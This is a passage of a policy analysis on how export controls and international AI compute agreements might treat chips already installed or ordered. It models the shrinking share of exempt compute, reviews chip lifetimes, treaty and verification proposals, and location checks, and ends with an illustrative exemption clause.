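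Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies there, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. He added that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get around them. Singapore has not promised to end rental contracts that only American law forbids.

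Neither Malaysia nor Singapore opposed the rule as openly as the Dutch opposed the MATCH Act. The Netherlands is home to a company that Washington needs, while Malaysia and Singapore need American chips for data centres they have yet to fill. American tenants of those data centres may also gain from the rule. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expected demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, which would reduce the loss for local builders.

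Investors were worried before the rule came out. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of 10 November as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. One investment analyst said if Megaspeed accounted for much of YTL's capacity, it would be uncertain whether the contracts were enforceable and whether other customers would replace it. An operator might have to pay for a building and its electricity while the tenant argued that the change in law had ended the lease.

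For Chinese AI companies, the rule mainly raises the price of the best chips. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that some have been combining older Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, while those competing at the cutting edge could rent newer chips in South-East Asia. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the higher cost would slow innovation at these companies but benefit Chinese chipmakers, which would have the domestic market to themselves. Triolo, the analyst who made a similar argument about ASML, said Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and Chinese manufacturers could not keep up with demand, though he thought this might begin to change in 2027.

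## How much computing would an exemption let through, and for how long?

Reactors and well-serviced lithography machines can run for decades, so an exemption for either can matter for a long time. AI chips seem to last five to ten years, but those already installed become a small share of the world's computing capacity much sooner, because suppliers have recently expanded that capacity two- to threefold every year.

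### A model of the exempt share

Suppose exempt chips provide a share s of the world's AI computing power on the cut-off date. Each year a fraction d of them stops working, and the world total grows by a factor of g. After t years, the exempt chips provide this share of the total:

s × ((1 − d)/g)^t

In an invented example, the world has 100 units of computing power, of which 10 are exempt. Each year, a tenth of the exempt chips fail (d = 0.1) and the world total grows 2.5-fold (g = 2.5). After one year, 9 exempt units remain out of 250, or 3.6% of the total.

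Suppose the agreement also exempts signed contracts, under which suppliers deliver 20 more units by the end of the first year.

| Years after cut-off | World total | Exempt share, installed chips only | Exempt share with signed orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 250 | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 625 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

After three years, chips from the signed orders still make up more than two thirds of the exempt computing. Negotiators could argue for months over installed chips and still exempt twice as much computing through the clause on contracts.

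### How long do AI chips last?

The loss rate d should count only chips that stop computing, not chips that only lose value. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building computers from second-hand parts, the price of Nvidia's V100, released in 2018, had fallen 99.4% to $60 by March 2026. The price of the A100, released two years later, had fallen 84.2% to $1,900. But a working V100 still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. Its price fell mainly because newer chips do more, and g already includes those chips, so using the fall in price as d would count the same change twice.

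Company accounts are a poor guide for the same reason. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of some servers' useful life from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years the same month, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit, Hudson Labs reports.

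The investor Michael Burry says the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips last, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees. Rajgopal (2026) replies in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips can still work, but that this doesn't prove the companies' accounts are right. For an export control, it matters more that a chip can still run a model after its owner has written it down to zero.

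Data on failures are scarce, and the best-known dataset supports very different values of d. It covers 18,688 Nvidia processors in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss of 30% a year because Titan's processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But some failed unusually early, and replacements installed in 2017 did much better. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks only at the best-cooled part of the machine, where over 95% survived three years, a loss of less than 2% a year. Even in the worst positions there, more than 60% survived six years, a loss of about 8% a year.

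Goedecke, an engineer, also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous source, apparently in a paid interview. He counters it with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. The executive was describing his own product, but *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports similar practice at a French public supercomputer centre, where operators run chips hard for five or six years and then use them more lightly for several more.

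These lifetimes depend on repairs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of these failures needed the vendor to fix them. If nothing were repaired and each failure removed an equal amount of computing, an operator would lose 22–46% of its capacity in a year. That is an upper limit, since operators can fix some faults themselves, but it suggests that whether an agreement exempts servicing could affect d more than the quality of the chips does. Spare capacity would also help. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on a large AI system and projected that bigger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failures.

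With parts and repairs available, a loss of 2–10% a year seems reasonable, and 30% looks high.

Chips stop being used for the most demanding work earlier. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, gives a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Many of these chips are then used to run finished models for customers.

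### How fast is the world's stock growing?

Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform compared with Nvidia's H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. It projected that the total would grow two- to threefold in 2026, because spending was rising about 70% a year and chips were becoming about 30% more cost-effective. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a year's growth at 2.6-fold. An older Epoch AI estimate was 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

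These figures are uncertain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate, and the totals include retired chips. Including them probably makes little difference, since most of the stock is less than two years old.

The next table gives the share that a 10% exemption for installed chips leaves after three years.

| Yearly growth of world total | 2% lost a year | 10% lost a year | 30% lost a year |
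| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 1.18% | 0.91% | 0.43% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.60% | 0.47% | 0.22% |
| Threefold | 0.35% | 0.27% | 0.13% |

Growth matters slightly more than durability within these ranges, and it is harder to predict. New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If sales stopped growing, the exempt share would fall much more slowly. In the invented example, the world added 60 of its 100 units in the year before the cut-off. If it kept adding 60 a year, the installed exempt chips would still provide 2.6% of the total after three years, about five times the original figure.

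An agreement could slow this growth, and the more it did, the longer its exemptions would matter. If it somehow held the world total constant, the exempt chips would provide 7.3% of it after three years.

The result also depends on whether exempt chips are compared with the world's computing or one country's. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the AI computing sold worldwide but roughly a third of China's. A country that can no longer import chips will expand its stock more slowly than the rest of the world, so its exempt chips will remain important to it for much longer than their share of the world total suggests.

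An agreement would need to specify whether smuggled chips count as installed. Customs records might not show how many chips were smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

### Signed orders compared with installed chips

Chip companies don't consistently publish even their exact sales, so outsiders have to estimate unfilled orders indirectly. Some of the chips they count as sold are not yet running. Epoch AI thinks that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The other 4 to 8 million were worth between a quarter and two thirds of the operating stock. An exemption that attaches to delivery could cover many of them, while one that attaches to installation would not. (Nvidia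 may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so some of these were probably still in transit or at a server maker.)

If the world's installed computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, exempting one year of the whole industry's orders would let through at least one and a half times as much computing power as exempting every chip now installed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, equal to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

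A restricted buyer would hold only part of these orders. According to Epoch AI, the chips Nvidia made for China accounted for about 15% of its sales while their export was legal. In the invented example, 15% of the first year's growth would be about 22 units, so signed orders for 20 are plausible. The comparison is rough because Nvidia is only one supplier and the chips it made for China were weaker.

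Contracts that run for several years could exempt much more. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the planned addition is more than five times its existing capacity. OpenAI's forecast is not a signed order, and an agreement among American allies would hardly restrict the company. But in April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google that will take years to complete. If a restricted buyer had a similar contract, an exemption for "existing contracts" might cover chips that were still being designed when the buyer signed.

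A single rental contract can also cover a lot of computing. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is around 2% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

### What better algorithms do for old chips

The strongest objection to the model is that it counts operations without measuring what developers can do with them. Suppose better algorithms triple the useful work from each operation every year. After three years, the 7.3 units left of the original 10 would do as much as 197 units could have done at the cut-off, about twenty times the original amount. Their share of the world total would still be only 0.5% if everyone else had the same algorithms.

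Whether this is a serious problem depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments want to keep a lead over a rival, the share is the better measure. If they want to stop a company from ever training a model that could help someone build a weapon, the absolute amount matters, and old chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. An agreement with that aim would need an end date for the exemption on installed chips too.

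The threefold gain is an assumption. At a twofold gain, the surviving chips would do about six times the original work. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, which suggests faster progress. But these falls in price overstate the contribution of algorithms because they also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, and an owner of exempt chips could run these smaller models.

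However, old chips don't benefit from every improvement. Some recent progress came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster only on chips designed for it. Newer chips may also handle some work better than their official speeds suggest. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips explain that difference, the exempt chips would provide less than 0.1% of the capacity to run agents after three years.

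### Buying before the deadline

In the model, s is fixed, but buyers can increase it if they see the cut-off coming. China's heavy purchases of immersion DUV machines after 2022 fit this pattern. But its plants were expanding anyway, so the figures can't show how many of the machines it bought because it feared new controls.

The evidence on Nvidia's chips is weaker because it comes from one unnamed source's estimate of purchases during the disputed gap in enforcement. If Chinese companies bought 300,000 chips in that period and all were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 680,000 H100s, more than 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. Purchases that large would significantly increase the computing let through by an exemption for installed chips, but nobody has published a count of the chips bought.

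Even without a rush to buy, a late cut-off lets through much more AI computing than lithography equipment, relative to what is already installed. A 240-day delay, like the one in the House version of the MATCH Act, would add about 17% to China's stock of immersion machines at the 2025 rate. AI computing that grows 2.5-fold a year would grow by 83% in the same period.

Memory makers and other suppliers already struggle to meet demand, which limits how many chips buyers can rush to install but not how many contracts they can sign. Advance warning of an agreement can therefore benefit buyers more if the agreement exempts existing contracts than if it exempts only chips that have arrived.

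### Keeping old equipment longer

Exemptions can also reduce d, because they give owners a reason to keep old equipment. American air-pollution law, for example, exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins argued that setting stricter standards for newer equipment than for older equipment slows the replacement of old equipment and, under some conditions, can leave pollution higher than with no rule at all.

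An owner of AI chips normally has good reason to upgrade. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so a data centre short of electricity can do more computing by switching. But an operator that can't lawfully buy a B200 will keep its A100s until they break. If the exemption stays with a chip when its owner sells it, even a $60 V100 may gain value, because some buyers will have no legal way to get anything newer.

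But slow replacement is less of a problem for export controls than for pollution rules. It defeats the purpose of a pollution rule because a new power plant is usually cleaner than an old one, whereas an export control is meant to keep new, more powerful AI chips from certain buyers. Slow replacement also has little effect on the world share. In the 2.5-fold case, reducing the yearly loss from 30% to 2% raises the share after three years from 0.22% to 0.60%.

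The effect is more serious for lithography machines, which last much longer if serviced and keep producing new chips. At the Center for Technology & Statecraft's estimated rate for the NXT:1980i, ten exempt machines could support the production of three million chips equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C in three years, unless the machines deteriorated first from lack of service.

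## What do proposals for AI compute agreements do with existing chips?

Some proposals for international limits on AI computing would cover chips that are already running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in preventing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider such AI an extinction risk but admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

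### Treaties with inspectors

Under the draft, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and ban any cluster outside monitored facilities that has more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the hypothetical operator's 600 running chips were H100s, it would have more than 37 times the limit and would have to accept monitoring. The BIS threshold for rentals, 12 million TPP, is about 47 times the draft's limit and counts only the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

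Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number as well as their share of the total, so exempting old chips could be dangerous even if new ones soon far outnumber them. Suppose an agreement had exempted a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a tenth of those exempted chips failed each year. About 1.5 million would be left after three years. That might be less than 1% of the world's computing power by then, but it would still fill almost five data centres the size of xAI's Colossus 1.

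This reply is convincing for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building even one dangerous system, but less so for a supplier group that only wants to keep a rival behind.

The draft is more lenient towards existing AI models. Owners could keep using them, but further training of a model made before the treaty would be limited to 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model. This resembles the Dutch rule that lets ASML maintain a machine in China but not improve it.

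The draft would also leave existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could therefore break the treaty and quickly start building superintelligence. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option to preserve the safe uses of today's AI.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) relies more on reporting. The countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the IAEA. Those in charge of AI computing would report their compute use to their own government and the agency. The agency and its member countries would then agree on limits, which the countries would write into law.

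The reporting duty falls on whoever is responsible for the computing, so it could cover old chips as well as new ones. But the plan also relies on hardware that reports its own use to the agency. Manufacturers can build this reporting function into new chips much more easily than they can add it to chips already sold.

Both plans borrow mainly from the nuclear treaties and their inspections, but they also use export controls, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. Members could not sell advanced chips to non-members. The draft treaty goes further by allowing only its parties to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This restriction would apply even to chips that a non-member had bought before the treaty.

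### Coalitions of suppliers

The United States leads a coalition on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. Eleven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it aims to help trusted partners compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. In June 2026 the State Department published a further declaration, in which nearly three dozen countries committed to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). Limits on chips that members' companies already own would fit poorly with that commitment, so Pax Silica is probably more useful for identifying governments to invite to a compute agreement than as a text to amend.

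According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 chip rule has an exception for the United Arab Emirates that depends on who takes part in a sale. A company without preapproval cannot use it, no matter how old its contract is. The US government could still include terms for older chips in its separate compute agreements with Gulf governments.

A smaller export control regime among the allies that make chips and chip tools would face legal and practical obstacles. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Netherlands and Japan can't control goods on their own unless the Wassenaar Arrangement already does. That claim is hard to reconcile with the national rules on chip tools that both countries adopted in 2023. But CSIS points out that joining a "mini-regime" would take both countries a lot of legislative work, and that governments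 may resist a system imposed by Congress rather than negotiated with them.

According to the commentary, BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has cut back contact between its staff and foreign governments. This matters more for exemptions than for a general export ban, which is fairly easy to write without those experts. An exemption for particular chips and contracts requires officials who can tell a repair from an upgrade and who regularly talk to their counterparts abroad.

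### What would inspectors have to check?

| Treatment of existing chips | What someone must verify | Possible methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt them | That each chip arrived by the cut-off date | Customs papers and the supplier's delivery records |
| Register them | Each chip's identity, location and owner | Site audits, signed statements, location software |
| Move them to monitored sites | That no large cluster remains elsewhere | Sales records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections |
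| Cap their use | How much computing goes into training | Inspectors on site, and eventually tamper-resistant features on the chip |
| Buy them out | That the owner hands over every chip and none returns to use | Serial numbers and witnessed destruction |

An exemption needs the least checking, especially if it has no conditions after the cut-off date. A register is harder to check because it has to be complete. A manufacturer could compare the serial numbers it has sold with those that owners register, but an unregistered number might belong to a scrapped chip or a smuggled one. Buyers of smuggled chips have a strong reason not to register them, because registering could reveal a violation. An amnesty would encourage these buyers to come forward but would also reward the smuggling.

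Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would work between rivals, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their draft therefore combines mandatory reporting with intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites that another country suspects.

A requirement to move chips to monitored sites would be hard to enforce against small hidden clusters. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 16 of them draw up to about 11 kilowatts, too little to stand out in the electricity use of a large office building. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding thousands of chips in one place.

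Under the draft, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, approves challenge inspections and makes its proactive decisions by consensus. Either country might therefore be able to block an inspection of its own sites, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block changes they dislike. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence.

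The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit meant to be too high for small clusters to reach quickly. By its figures, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years running continuously at full speed to reach it. If a company links several small clusters, the draft counts them as one if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work on a task together.

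Better algorithms would weaken this cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train an AI to a given level fall threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now, 16 chips could do what 432 can do today. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as chips. A supplier group would be unlikely to restrict research.

In a buy-out, the supplier countries would pay owners to give up their chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the hypothetical operator's 600 running chips would cost about $19 million. The chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $20 billion. The price would fall if governments waited, since old chips lose value quickly.

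But if owners expected a generous price, they could buy extra chips to sell to the government. They could also spend the money on newer chips from a country outside the agreement. A buy-out makes most sense for a small number of chips that an owner cannot easily replace.

### Location checks for chips already abroad

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server at a known place. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a message and its reply take no more than 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. No part of mainland China is that close to Kuala Lumpur, so a reply that fast to a server there would show that the chip had not moved to mainland China. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, and a missing reply could mean that the chip is broken, switched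 off or smuggled.

The server must also verify that the answer comes from the right chip. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports compulsory checks, says that advanced AI chips already have the necessary security features and that prototypes work on Nvidia chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland.

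Nvidia has since introduced its own tracking. In early November 2026 it reportedly began requiring South-East Asian cloud firms that wanted to become official partners to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence system. It had not made clear whether existing partners must also enrol (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States would have to use the system. It also plans site inspections after delivery but has not disclosed penalties for firms that refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

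Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can cover chips that are already installed because customers add its software to their servers. It runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report. An agreement that exempts old chips on condition that owners prove their location might therefore need human audits for H100s and anything older.

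Coverage is also still small. Nvidia says the system monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even 100,000 B300s would have less than 2% of the AI computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on chips sent abroad. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required companies to fit a chip with location verification "before" they exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip that had already reached its buyer and stayed there would not have needed the verification.

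In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed a broader version. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a signed statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or timed replies to a server. The requirement excludes chips inside the United States.

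The amendment does not expressly cover or exempt chips exported before enactment. Its main requirement seems to apply to new transactions, so the hypothetical operator could probably keep running its old chips without a mechanism. Selling them to another Malaysian company would be a transfer, so the requirement would apply. BIS also treats some changes of customer as transfers, so taking on a new Chinese tenant might trigger the requirement too.

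The department's enforcement powers are wider than the main requirement. It could verify the location and owner of a chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of it, which taken literally covers chips sold years ago. But companies have to supply information for this record only about chips "being exported" or transferred, which again suggests new transactions. So the department might have the power to ask where an old chip is without a clear right to an answer.

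If the department later adopted better mechanisms, it could require them only when a company exports or transfers a chip. Chips exported earlier could keep the older mechanism, so the amendment in effect contains a small grandfathering exemption. The amendment also does not tell the department to require a kill switch, so a chip that failed a check could keep working. The department would have to enforce the rule through penalties or by refusing further exports.

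According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act is one of the two AI chip bills due to join the MATCH Act in the final defence package. The version in that package may treat existing chips differently.

None of these location checks can show who is using a chip over a network. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed, the cloud firm the United States later blacklisted, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Even an accurate count would not show who had rented the chips. An agreement that limits rentals would also need customer records.

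### How good is the nuclear comparison?

The best argument for comparing chips with nuclear goods is that few companies can supply them, and a new entrant would need plants that are extremely expensive and slow to build. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips are specialised and costly, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them. A handful of governments could therefore control most of the supply, as they did with reactors.

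Nuclear practice also offers a way to include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, although many governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Once they leave the factory, AI chips are harder to track than nuclear reactors. China's 2004 list of exempt nuclear projects could name each plant, and outsiders can see a reactor from the air. Manufacturers produce millions of AI chips, and a lorry can move hundreds of them overnight. People can also use chips remotely, which has no real equivalent in the reactor trade.

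AI chips also differ from nuclear reactors because better software may let a developer get something like three times as much output from the same hardware each year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons, so its record offers limited comfort to anyone who believes that a single failure would be fatal.

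China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so other members could at least ask it about its sales to Pakistan. But a chip group made up of American allies would exclude China, and Huawei already makes AI chips there. A buyer that the group refused might turn to Huawei, which would make an exemption less useful as a bargaining concession.

China's supply still depends heavily on foreign tools. According to CSIS, its own lithography production meets only about 1% of its needs, though a December 2025 rule requires chip plants to source at least half of their equipment domestically. The nuclear comparison therefore fits lithography machines much better than chips, because the machines are few, large and dependent on their maker's service, and it fits rented computing least well. For the machines, negotiators could copy the nuclear idea of listing exempt projects almost unchanged, but for chips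 they would need serial numbers and rules about customers.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. In this example, a group of suppliers agrees to stop selling advanced AI chips to certain companies but wants to exempt what those companies have already bought. The hypothetical agreement takes effect and becomes public on 1 July 2027.

| Part | Wording | Problem it addresses |
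| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off date | The limits do not apply to listed chips that the buyer received, or ordered under a signed contract, before 1 July 2027. This date also applies to suppliers that join later. | Suppliers that sign new deals while negotiating their entry |
| Closed list | By 1 September 2027 each supplier government gives the others the serial number, site, owner and tenant of every exempt chip, and the model and number of those still to come. Nobody may add to the list afterwards. | Old deals that grow, a risk with Russia's arms contracts with Iran |
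| Evidence of contract | For chips still to come, the government provides a contract for a fixed number of a named model and a bank record of a payment before the cut-off date. Options and framework agreements do not count. | Backdated contracts, and broad claims of the kind that the nuclear group's reported 2006 rule addressed |
| Servicing and expansion | Suppliers may repair listed chips and replace failed ones. Replacements may not have more total computing power than the failed chips, which the owner must hand over first. | Upgrades and expansions disguised as repairs |
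| Change of use | A chip loses its exemption if its owner sells it, moves it to another site, or rents it, directly or through another company, to a restricted customer that is not on the list. | Old chips that begin to serve new customers |
| End date | The exemption ends on 31 December 2027 for chips that have not arrived and on 1 July 2031 for all others. | Exemptions that last indefinitely |

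To prevent a rush of orders before July, negotiators would have to keep the cut-off date mostly secret or limit how many undelivered chips each buyer may receive. A limit would break some genuine contracts, however.

Supplier governments can't easily force foreign owners to provide the information for the list, but they can refuse repairs and replacements to owners that don't cooperate. Confidentiality agreements with tenants would still be an obstacle, as they are in Malaysia, so the group might have to let an independent auditor see the tenants' names.

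The rule limits replacements by total computing power because manufacturers eventually stop making old models. If three H100s failed and the supplier had only B200s, it could send just one, because a B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100 and two would exceed the limit.

The part on changes of use follows the November 2026 rule, which also covers more than the direct customer (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Someone would therefore have to check who owns each new tenant and whom it works for.

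Leading developers have kept training new models on a chip for roughly four years after its release. A group that mainly wanted to preserve its lead could accept a later end date for an exemption, while one worried about any large unmonitored cluster would want an earlier date.

Under this clause, the hypothetical operator could keep the 650 chips it had received by 1 July and could also receive the 50 at sea and the 300 not yet made, if it had paid a deposit. It could keep its present tenant until 2031. If the manufacturer delivered only 200 of the last 300 chips by the end of December, the operator would lose its exemption for the other 100.
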